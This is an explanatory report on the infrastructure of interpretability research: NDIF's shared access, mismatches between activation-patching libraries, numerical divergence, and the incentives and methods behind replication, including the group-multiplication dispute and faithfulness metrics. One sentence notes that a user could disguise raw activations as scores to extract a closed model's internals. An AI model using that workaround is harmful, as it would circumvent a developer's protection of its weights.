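NDIF runs on Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In mid-2026, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, it had one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. NDIF listed the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and the 405-billion-weight version and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 as "warm". "Hot" presumably means that a model is already loaded, and "warm" that NDIF loads it on request.

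Memory limits help explain the division. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB between them, enough for the 405-billion-weight Llama at two bytes per weight (810 GB) or R1 at one byte (671 GB), but not both. A trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight would not fit. The four listed models are also old by the field's standards, since the Llamas date from July 2024 and R1 from January 2025. NDIF has advertised loading other models on request, including checkpoints, so the choice is wider than the list suggests, but still limited to models that fit in its memory.

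Nobody has published a good count of NDIF's users. Its online chat community has more than 1,200 members, but people can join without running an experiment. NDIF's home page reports more than 110 papers that used "NDIF and NNsight", while NDIF listed 32 under "Research Using NDIF" in April 2026. NNsight also works on a researcher's own computer, so many of the 110 papers may not have used the shared machines. An earlier home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, reported "1000+ research citations", a still weaker measure because authors often cite tools they did not use.

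Use of the publicly funded machines is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts it to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone may run the software on other hardware. People who don't program can run experiments through Workbench, a browser application.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for the project through a $9 million grant to Northeastern, announced in 2024. NSF pays in stages and had committed about $6.2 million by August 2025, up from $1.6 million at the start, according to the award record in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The award ends on 30 April 2028.

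Later support could come from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing time and already supplies NDIF. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a move from a pilot to a "sustained national capability" and presents NDIF as one of the projects that benefit, but it does not promise NDIF a budget after 2028. Computing time alone would not be enough, because NDIF also needs people to maintain the server, add new models and help users.

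### Evidence that shared access has helped

NDIF has users beyond its founders. Outside programmers have built tools on it, and Heithoff and colleagues installed its server software at a German university. But 32 papers is a modest number for a field of this size, and some of them may come from Northeastern itself.

There is less evidence that NDIF has led to findings that researchers would otherwise have struggled to reach. A list of papers cannot show this, because a group that used NDIF might have rented GPUs instead. The European trial gives more direct evidence of what researchers do with access. The organisers chose 16 researchers from seven countries out of 29 applicants, partly because those chosen needed a lot of computing power. Between May and June 2025 they had free use of models with up to 70 billion weights, and on the busiest day they sent more than 700 requests. Yet they mostly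 used GPT-2 and a model with 8 billion weights, and only occasionally used the largest model.

This could mean that a lack of hardware was never the main reason for studying small models. But the trial lasted about six weeks, which is too short to settle the matter, since people learning a new tool sensibly start with a small model. Models spread over several GPUs also sometimes crashed, which gave users a practical reason to avoid the largest ones.

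A better test would follow the whole field over several years. In the literature survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, in 2019–2020 the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model under study, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. If shared access matters, this ratio should have stopped growing among researchers who can use NDIF, and it should be lower for them than for similar researchers without access. The rule about US affiliation allows a natural but imperfect comparison, because American universities also differ from others in funding and ties to companies.

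NDIF does reduce duplicated effort, at least in engineering. Ten groups that each set up the 405-billion-weight Llama at two bytes per weight need at least 110 GPUs of 80 GB, while ten groups that take turns using one copy need eleven. Users in the European trial also reported saving time. About half estimated that they saved 10–30%, a third 30–50%, and one person more than 50%. However, few people answered (the shares are consistent with three, two and one out of six), and all of them were estimating how long the work would have taken otherwise.

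Shared access does not prevent duplicated research, because two groups can send the same experiment to the same model in the same week without learning of each other. The intervention graph could have helped, since researchers can publish it as a file and let others rerun exactly the same operations on the same copy of the model, which would make reproduction much easier. But journals or authors would have to share the files, and an old file may need an old version of the software because NNsight's design has changed.

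### Limits of the shared service

People who share a model have to wait in a queue. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 people sending short requests at once to a model with 8 billion weights. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of people, and the waits became less predictable. Each request only retrieved one layer's output on a prompt of up to 24 words. Real experiments can be far longer, so a few heavy users could hold up everyone else. Running requests in parallel would help, as would more GPUs, but those would require more funding.

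Remote access also limits what users can run. They can use only models that NDIF can host, and they need the model developer's permission where a licence requires it. NNsight's technical documentation includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote runs, so code that works on a laptop may not work on the server. Some restriction of this kind is hard to avoid because researchers now send code instead of a graph of known operations, and that code could harm the server or its other users. The restriction most affects researchers inventing new methods, whose code is the least likely to use only approved modules.

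The service also depends on very few people. NDIF lists a director, four other lead researchers, three software engineers and an outreach manager, all at Northeastern. If the grant ended without a replacement, the software would remain available because its code is public, but free access would end. Heithoff and colleagues showed that another university can run a copy, and also why few have. When they tried to move the system to an existing university supercomputer, they had to rebuild parts of it because the supercomputer did not allow the packaging software that NDIF relies on. The supercomputer also allocated GPUs for limited periods, while a service like NDIF must run continuously.

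NDIF does not provide access to closed models such as Claude or GPT, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that the developers of those models could adopt its design. Because the experiment runs on the server, a company could return patching scores and withhold the raw activations that might reveal the model's weights. Even then, a user could disguise activations as scores and collect them one at a time.

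## Incompatible software libraries

Researchers who use NDIF have to write their experiments in NNsight, one of more than a dozen libraries for reading and changing activations. Code for one library rarely runs in another, and the same experiment can give different numbers in each. Many of these differences come from an early design decision about which version of a model the library should run.

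### Three ways to reach an activation

A developer who releases a model usually publishes its weights and the code that runs it. Most researchers run this code through Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face. Transformers uses PyTorch, a general toolkit for neural networks, which lets researchers attach a function called a hook to any module of a network. When the module finishes, the hook receives the module's output and can replace it. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that these hooks reach only the boundaries between modules, so researchers can't use them to read values from the middle of a module.

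The first versions of TransformerLens instead used one general implementation of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and converted each supported model's weights to fit it. An experiment written for GPT-2 then also ran on Llama, with the same names for corresponding locations in the network. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding models became the library's biggest problem. Someone had to reimplement every new architecture, any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs, and support fell behind the models that people wanted to study.

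NNsight, pyvene and the smaller baukit instead wrap the published code without changing it. Researchers describe their interventions in a configuration with pyvene and write them as ordinary Python with NNsight. Wrapping works for almost any PyTorch model and preserves the original computation, but it also preserves the original names, which vary between models. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*).

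A third group of tools modifies inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which companies use to run a model for many users at once. These servers are fast partly because they record the sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it without involving the computer's main processor. An ordinary Python hook needs the main processor mid-run, so the server has to go back to launching each operation separately. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) measured the slowdown on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Changing the activations of a single layer raised the time per generated word by 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% in the paper's own system, which builds the intervention into the recorded sequence.

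| Approach | Speed | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the model (TransformerLens before 3.0) | Good for short experiments, slow to load | Only models that someone has reimplemented | Errors in the rewrite can change the results |
| Wrap the original code (NNsight, pyvene, PyTorch hooks) | Limited by the original code | Almost any PyTorch model | Runs the published computation, but updates to it can break experiments |
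| Modify an inference server (OrigaMI and other vLLM-based tools) | Close to the server's full speed | Models that the server supports, often with fewer hook points | The server's optimised arithmetic gives slightly different numbers |

Speed matters more in some experiments than in others. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched activations for 32 prompts on the same Llama model, which took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with each of baukit, pyvene, TransformerLens and NNsight. Loading the model took about 21 seconds in TransformerLens and 6 or less in the others, probably because TransformerLens first converted the weights. The differences were larger when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested its plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, by generating 1,000 answers with a model of 30 billion weights and saving one layer's activations throughout. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as plain Transformers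 and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens.

These findings are compatible because patching a short prompt takes one pass through the network, while generating a long answer takes a pass for every word, and inference servers excel at generating long answers. A researcher who patches GPT-2 small has little reason to switch to a server-based tool, but one who studies long chains of thought may need it. Each comparison also comes from the developers of one of the competing tools. *vLLM-Lens* ran its test on the cluster where its own software had been tuned, and reports that a forthcoming version of NNsight was equally fast on one GPU.

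In April 2026 TransformerLens stopped rewriting models. Version 3.0 keeps the Hugging Face code and adds an adapter for each architecture, which maps the original modules to a common set of names. Larson reports support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. TransformerLens and NNsight can now run the same underlying code, which narrows one gap between the libraries. Researchers may also have less reason to study old models, because those who had built their work on TransformerLens could easily study only the models it supported. If that was a serious obstacle, their choice of models should become more varied after 2026.

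### One patch in two libraries

The John-and-Mary patch shows what still differs. Both programs below save GPT-2 small's activation at the last word of the first prompt, between layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), and insert it into the run on the second prompt. The first uses the older TransformerLens interface, which still works in version 3:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

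model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
place = "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(first_prompt)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -1] = cache[place][:, -1]
    return activation

logits = model.run_with_hooks(second_prompt, fwd_hooks=[(place, patch)])
```

The second uses the current syntax of NNsight:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

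model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(first_prompt):
    saved = model.transformer.h[7].output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace(second_prompt):
    model.transformer.h[7].output[:, -1] = saved
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The first program patches the input of layer 8, and the second patches the output of layer 7. These are the same place, but someone who copies the number 8 into the second program without noticing the change from input to output will patch one layer too late. The preferred name in the new TransformerLens interface is different again, `blocks.8.hook_in`. Word positions can also shift, because TransformerLens by default puts a start-of-text marker before the prompt and NNsight does not. The programs above count from the end, so they still patch the last word, but code that patches the fifth position would patch a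 different word in each library. The extra marker also slightly changes the activations.

Normalisation causes a less visible difference. Before a layer's components read the activations, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. If n is the standardised list, g the gains and c the offsets, and the next component has weights W and bias b, that component computes

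W(g ⊙ n + c) + b = (W diag(g)) n + (Wc + b)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The older TransformerLens loader works out the two brackets on the right in advance, which folds the gains and offsets into the weights. The network's predictions stay the same, but a researcher who reads the activation just after normalisation gets n in one library and g ⊙ n + c in the other. The loader also centres whatever each component adds to the running activations, so a toy contribution of (3, 1, 5) becomes (0, −2, 2). This is harmless to the output, because the next normalisation would have subtracted the mean anyway.

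Folding and centring don't affect the John-and-Mary patch, since each program saves and inserts the activation in the same form. They do matter when a researcher moves a feature direction or an SAE between libraries, because the SAE then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. They can also change what is removed when a researcher deletes part of a model. Each attention head in GPT-2 passes on a constant, its value bias, along with information from the prompt. The older loader moves these constants out of the heads and into a bias for the whole layer. Setting a head's output to zero in that version removes only the part that depends on the prompt, while doing so in the original model in NNsight also removes the constant. Two researchers with correct code could therefore reach different conclusions about how much a head matters.

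TransformerLens changed its default handling of weights in version 3.0. According to its migration guide, the new interface leaves the weights unprocessed unless the researcher switches on a compatibility mode. If a paper names only the library, readers can therefore no longer tell which activations the researchers measured.

### Rounding and fast attention

Even with identical names and weights, two libraries can round differently. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical limits for the largest difference from the Hugging Face result. This difference is usually below 0.00005 with 32-bit numbers and the plainest method of computing attention. It can reach 0.0005 with a faster attention method and 0.01 with a common 16-bit format. On the John-and-Mary task, the two prompts' scores are 7.014 apart, so an error of 0.01 in the patched score would change the recovery by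 about 0.001. That is negligible for a patch that restores most of the score, but it matters more when ranking thousands of parts by tiny effects.

The guide also explains how to easily tell rounding differences from bugs by repeating both runs with 64-bit numbers. Rounding differences shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a difference caused by a bug stays about the same.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding errors. At each layer, they send a word to the highest-scoring few of many subnetworks, called "experts". If two experts score almost equally, a small rounding error can send the word to a different one, and later activations may then differ substantially. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* advises researchers to use more precise numbers for such models or to skip processing the weights.

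The method of computing attention also determines what researchers can inspect. The plain method builds a full table of how much each word attends to every earlier word. Faster methods such as FlashAttention work through the table in small blocks and never store it, so researchers have no table to read or patch. Dumas' library switches to the slower method when a researcher asks for attention weights. Blum and colleagues altered a fast method to keep only weights above a threshold τ. Each word's attention weights sum to one, so at most 1/τ weights per word can exceed the threshold in each head. With τ = 0.01, the system stores at most 100 weights per word in each head, however long the text. Their change raised the time per generated word by 4.9%, while recomputing the attention weights separately raised it by 22.7%.

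Measuring a model sometimes changes its output. Yu and colleagues compared the output of a small Qwen model on vLLM with and without hooks at various places. Most hooks left the output identical to the last bit, but in 16-bit arithmetic, hooks on the queries or keys, the two lists of numbers from which a head computes attention, changed it. The software normally merges several operations and keeps the values between them at higher precision, but a hook forces it to write those values to memory, which rounds them. The difference disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. A researcher who compares a hooked run with an unhooked one could mistake the rounding difference for a small effect of the intervention, and can avoid the problem by keeping the same hooks in both runs.

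Batching can have a similar effect. *Numerical Stability*, part of the documentation for the gradient library Bergson, warns that with fast attention the gradient for one example can depend on which other examples are in its batch. Bergson includes a test to find the setting that prevents this with the least computational overhead.

### A bug without an error message

Dumas documents an update that affected many experiments at once. Layers of Llama and Qwen models used to return a tuple whose first item was the array of activations, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get the array. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, these layers have returned the array itself, so `output[0]` now selects the first prompt in the batch.

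A researcher might measure how much a layer matters by setting its output to zero for 32 prompts. After the update, the old line `layer.output[0][:] = 0` zeroes the output for only one prompt and leaves the other 31 unchanged. The average effect falls to about a thirty-second of its true size, so the layer looks unimportant. The program gives no error message, and a test with a single prompt would seem to work.

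Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but doesn't name the experiments, so it is unclear whether any published conclusions were wrong. The case is still good evidence that an ordinary software update can alter results without anyone changing the experiment. It also shows that a safeguard can take little effort. Each time nnterp loads a model, it checks that activations have the expected shape and that interventions change the output. Dumas reports that these checks caught the problem on the day of the update.

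### Goodfire's system for a trillion-weight model

Companies that study very large models often build their own tools, as Anthropic did with Garçon. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes one such system in unusual detail. The company wanted to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, and needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). At the 100 tokens per second that Goodfire gives for a naive approach, this would have taken almost a year.

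Goodfire made its own version of SGLang and added a route by which activations leave the GPU without holding up the model:

1. The server copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, which is fast, and continues with the run.
2. A separate thread on the main processor waits until the copy is complete and moves it to ordinary memory.
3. Another thread works out which text each activation came from, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

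The last step is hard because SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list and cuts long texts into pieces to keep the GPUs busy, so the software has to reassemble each document afterwards. The model was also split across eight GPUs, each of which did part of every calculation. Goodfire saved activations only at a point where the GPUs had already combined their results, so it did not have to gather the parts. It also did not use recorded GPU sequences, because these mainly speed up writing new text and Goodfire only needed the model to read existing text.

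One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could finish in six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 kB per token. Goodfire then trained the SAE and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought as the model wrote it.

Goodfire published the design but kept its version of SGLang private, so other groups can copy the idea but must rewrite the software. Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland describe a very similar pipeline, which copies data quickly inside the GPU and uses a separate process to move it out and restore its labels. The *vLLM-Lens* developers also had to work out which tokens belonged to which request, and they too save activations where the GPUs have already combined their results. Some repetition was unavoidable because the teams used different servers and had different aims, but three groups still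 solved much the same problem separately. This is clearer evidence of duplicated work than is available in most of the field, although it concerns engineering rather than scientific findings.

### One more standard

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, released its own library, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026. The library uses vLLM by default and runs all of Neuronpedia's analysis tools. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports 34 standard hook points that work across architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. On a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of plain Transformers, and in one demonstration interp-engine generated the same text about seven times as fast. The two figures probably differ because throughput counts many requests at once.

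Neuronpedia checked more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability libraries. Lin writes that the checks uncovered several incorrect outputs in other libraries, which Neuronpedia helped to fix. All of these figures come from Neuronpedia itself, and in the announcement Lin doesn't list the errors or say whether they affected any research. But Neuronpedia published the comparison scripts, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the checks.

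The errors are an argument for having more than one library, because nobody could have found them by comparing outputs if everyone had used the same code. Such comparisons are most informative between programs that have their own implementations of the model, as vLLM and Transformers do. TransformerLens 3, NNsight and nnterp can all run the same Hugging Face code, so agreement among them is little evidence that the code is correct.

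It is doubtful so far that interp-engine will unify the field's tools. In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia was using NNsight for several models and hoped to work more closely with its developers. Seven months later, Neuronpedia had written its own replacement. The place that the two programs above patch now has several supposedly standard names. It is `blocks.8.hook_in` in TransformerLens and `layers_input[8]` in nnterp, and interp-engine has its own set of hook points.

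Other groups also released tools in 2026. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) appeared in March because the standard vLLM package gave no access to attention heads or activations. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) followed in April, for models of up to 70 billion weights spread over several GPUs. The systems by Yu and colleagues and by Blum and colleagues came out in May and July. In November, less than three months after interp-engine, *Undercurrent* (2026) presented another library with support for vLLM. It is meant for live services, where a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) may have to stop one user's request within a time limit without disturbing the others.

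These tools overlap but are not interchangeable, because their users have different needs. A company monitoring live traffic needs strict time limits, while a student testing a new kind of patch needs access to unusual places in the network. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods and found that eight types of hook point covered all of them, which suggests that a modest common standard would be enough for much existing work. A shared list of names and set of tests would probably help more than persuading everyone to use one program.

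### Connecting the tools

Some developers have made libraries work together instead of replacing them. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, one of pyvene's creators made pyvene run on top of NNsight, so researchers can keep pyvene's configurations and run them with NNsight. SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, lets researchers apply its SAEs to activations from any framework and write loaders for SAEs from other libraries. These loaders must account for each SAE's conventions as well as its file format. For example, some SAEs subtract a constant from each activation before analysing it and others don't, and an SAE loaded under the wrong convention still runs but gives poor results. SAELens' *Training SAEs* recommends turning off weight centring in TransformerLens, which keeps the SAE's inputs closer to the original model's activations.

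Linking circuit-tracer to NNsight is the best example of a connection between libraries that made new work possible. Circuit-tracer, Anthropic's open-source library for mapping how features influence one another, originally supported only selected models. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced a version that could use NNsight, which lets researchers apply circuit-tracer to any model in Transformers after writing a short list that matches the model's module names to the expected ones. Neuronpedia could then trace circuits in Google's Gemma 3. Three people from different projects did the work, and nobody had to learn a new tool because they added an option to an existing one.

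Coding agents may make such connections much easier to build. An agent can read the documentation of two libraries and translate an experiment from one to the other, and developers increasingly plan for this. NNsight comes with instructions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Lin expects that people will also use interp-engine through their agents. Larson is building a tool that has Claude draft the adapter for a new architecture. If this works well, researchers will no longer have to choose a model because a library they know supports it, or leave a result unchecked because its code uses a library they don't know.

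However, agents also make it cheap to write another library. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) observe in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool can now take a few dollars and a good prompt, but that the resulting tools are hard to find and poorly organised. Their newsletter introduces InterpKit, which runs common experiments on Hugging Face models with one-line commands. Lin says interp-engine was also built with AI assistance.

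The *vLLM-Lens* developers found that agents could add hook points fairly easily but still struggled to reason about vLLM's internals. A translated experiment can also run without errors but measure something different from the original, as the Transformers update showed. To check a translation, a researcher or an agent can run both versions on the same prompts and compare the activations at each matching hook point. If the activations differ, they can repeat the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic. This takes minutes for small models if the original code still runs.

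## Publication incentives and the shortage of replications

Good access, enough computing power and compatible software let researchers check each other's results but don't give them a reason to. Replications are scarce in mechanism research partly because they take a lot of work and earn little credit. Researchers also often lack a test for whether a replication has succeeded.

### What a replication costs and earns

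Researchers build careers on papers that conferences and journals accept, so what reviewers reward affects what researchers work on. Orgad and colleagues write that interpretability papers can win acceptance on the novelty of their methods alone, while reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". They argue for more useful research rather than more replications, but a replication is at the same disadvantage because it tests a method or claim that someone else has already published. Reviewers can apply another standard when a venue asks them to. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

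Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers who propose a new method usually have to show that it beats older ones on an established benchmark. They often rerun the older methods to make the comparison, so those methods get retested many times without anyone writing a replication paper. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability lacks this pressure because it has no agreed standards of success. Leaderboards for interpretability methods are recent, and for a long time a group could publish a new method without running any from other groups.

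Checking a study takes hours even when its code is available. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) timed three researchers as they worked through a checklist on published interpretability projects, rerunning the code and testing the findings on new data or another model. The researchers took an average of 3.35 hours per project. Rewriting the experiment from scratch would take much longer. Reviewers rarely have time for such checks, and they have more and more papers to read. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025.

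Researchers who replicate a study may gain little from it. They have little new to report if the replication confirms the original, and if it fails, they have to show that the fault lies in the original study and contradict colleagues in a small field. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) challenged a published explanation and thanked one of its co-authors, Neel Nanda, for telling them not to hold back "for fear of offending" him. Not every junior researcher can count on such a generous response.

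These incentives should produce many methods, each tested mainly by the people who proposed it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) provides some evidence of this. It compared how seven earlier studies had intervened on a network to find or test the parts responsible for a behaviour, and found that no two had used the same procedure. However, seven studies are a small selection, and different questions can justify different procedures. A stronger test would take all the methods published at the main conferences over several years and count how many another group had rerun.

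### Three explanations of one small network

The dispute that Stander and colleagues joined concerns a network with a single hidden layer. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects in a row, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a set of reversible operations that combine in this way a group. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to name the one that equals both together, written xy. It gives every candidate z a score:

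score(z) = bias(z) + Σ u(z) · ReLU(l(x) + r(y))

The sum runs over the network's neurons. Each neuron has three learned lists of numbers, l, r and u, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Researchers can easily confirm that a trained network gets all 14,400 pairs right, but they disagreed about why those lists work.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each rearrangement x so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement, ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). On this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. If z is correct, ρ(xy) and ρ(z⁻¹) cancel and the trace is as large as it can be. For example, the matrix for a rotation in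 a plane by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, which is largest when the rotations cancel and θ is zero.

Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence. The output scores matched the formula, with two representations explaining 84.8% of their variance. The input and output weights looked like tables of matrix entries, and the neurons' activations contained ρ(xy). Deleting the parts the explanation required destroyed the network's performance, and deleting the rest did not harm it.

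Ten months later, Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron tracks membership in a coset, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to fifth place. In one of their examples, a neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the number of the place where one rearrangement puts the first object, and subtracts the number of the place from which the other rearrangement moves an object to fifth. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0, and the combined rearrangement moves the first object to fifth place. If they are places 2 and 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the neuron fires, which rules out every rearrangement that moves the first object to fifth place. Other neurons cover the remaining combinations of object and place, and together they leave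 only one candidate for the combined rearrangement.

In the coset account, it matters only whether the sum is zero, so ReLU discards useful information whenever the sum is negative. Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps that information, and the networks' error fell. The matrix account does not predict this. They also reexamined the four kinds of evidence for matrix multiplication. Two were equally consistent with cosets. For the other two, the tables of matrices and the multiplication itself, they found no evidence except in the simplest case, a representation that records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

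**Vectors that change places.** Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that both earlier groups had missed. The matrices act on a small set of vectors by shuffling them among themselves. For rearrangements of four objects, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to two vectors from the set, b and b′, and all the neurons in a circuit share a further vector a:

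l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

Adding up the neurons for every pair, and relabelling the shuffled vectors, gives

score(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] · ReLU(a · (b − b′))

When z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, so the matrix drops out and the first factor becomes b · b′. This is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but the second factor is then zero, so the correct answer avoids what would have been the largest deductions. Wu and colleagues prove that for certain representations this always gives the correct answer the highest score.

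The new account explains both earlier groups' observations. The quantity b · ρ(x)a is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also takes just one value for each vector that b can turn into, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Both groups had correctly described single neurons but not how the neurons work together. The account also explains why networks in the first study learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the first representation and ten for the second, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

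### Why peer review did not settle the dispute

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. It then works out how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this difference, the real network must also be correct. A good explanation should let the program prove high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input.

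Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Testing every input showed that the networks were 100% accurate and took 2.20 seconds on average. Their own explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% in 0.75 seconds, and the coset explanation guaranteed 0%. With their explanation, the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee turned out to depart from the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The researchers therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

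The coset account could still be correct despite its 0%, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a strict calculation, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh.

The dispute was always public, though Lan and colleagues present it as a failure that better auditing could prevent. The first two papers appeared at the same conference, ICML, in 2023 and 2024, and the second has a whole section on its disagreement with the first. The first paper's reviewers had no rival account to compare it with, and the second paper's reviewers had to decide whether it deserved publication, which it could deserve without proving the first one wrong.

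Even a reviewer who wanted to settle the matter would have struggled to. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions such as swapping the two inputs' weights or changing their signs. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that could not be using cosets in the proposed way and got qualitatively similar results. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it. Wu and colleagues also used a new proof technique, which one of them, Jason Gross, had developed with other researchers in 2024, after both earlier accounts had appeared as preprints.

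The main obstacle here was therefore scientific. Both groups had released their code, the networks were small, and Chughtai discussed the work with the group that was challenging it. Still, it took 20 months to get from the first preprint to the third, and the resulting explanation covered about half of the networks. A dispute about a large language model would be harder to settle, because nobody can list all its inputs or give a formula for the correct answers.

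### One circuit with many scores

Researchers who study language models usually test a circuit by ablation, an intervention that removes the contribution of some parts of the network. They ablate everything outside the circuit and see how well the rest does the task. On the John-and-Mary task, the score is

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference ÷ full network's logit difference) × 100

A score above 100% means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the whole network's does, and a score below 0% means it favors the wrong one. "Interpretability in the Wild", which first described the circuit in GPT-2 small, reported 87%.

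Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable procedures. Some gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. These choices all affected the result:

| Change in procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole parts | Much higher |
| Substitute activations from one other prompt instead of an average over many | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
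| Ablate at every word position instead of using the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average activation from more prompts | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of averaging the logit differences first | Higher |

Averaging before or after dividing can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Both calculations are correct, but if a paper reports only "faithfulness", readers can't tell which one it used.

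The discoverers had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions, so ablating connections at those positions fits their hypothesis best. Doing so gave a median score well over 100%. Scores also varied a lot between prompts. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the network on average while behaving quite differently on many individual prompts.

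Miller and colleagues found that two ways of testing a connection can disagree even in a network whose workings are known exactly. Its programmers had compiled the network from a short program that reports what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about each letter's position. If a researcher replaces that connection's activations with zeros, the network fails, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. If the researcher instead substitutes activations from another text, the position information stays the same and nothing changes, so the connection seems irrelevant. An earlier study used the circuit found by zeroing as the correct answer when grading three automatic circuit-finding methods that rely on substitution, and none of them recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the circuit found by substitution,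 with two of them adapted to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

A second group that gets 40% where the first reported 87% may therefore have found an error or asked a slightly different question. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe exactly what they did and to decide which task they expect the circuit to perform, but don't recommend one correct procedure. For example, replacing activations with zeros tests whether a circuit also predicts that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages leaves that part of the task untested.

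### An AI agent that checks interpretability projects

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results (coherence), whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings extend to other data or models. Of the 30 projects tested, over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

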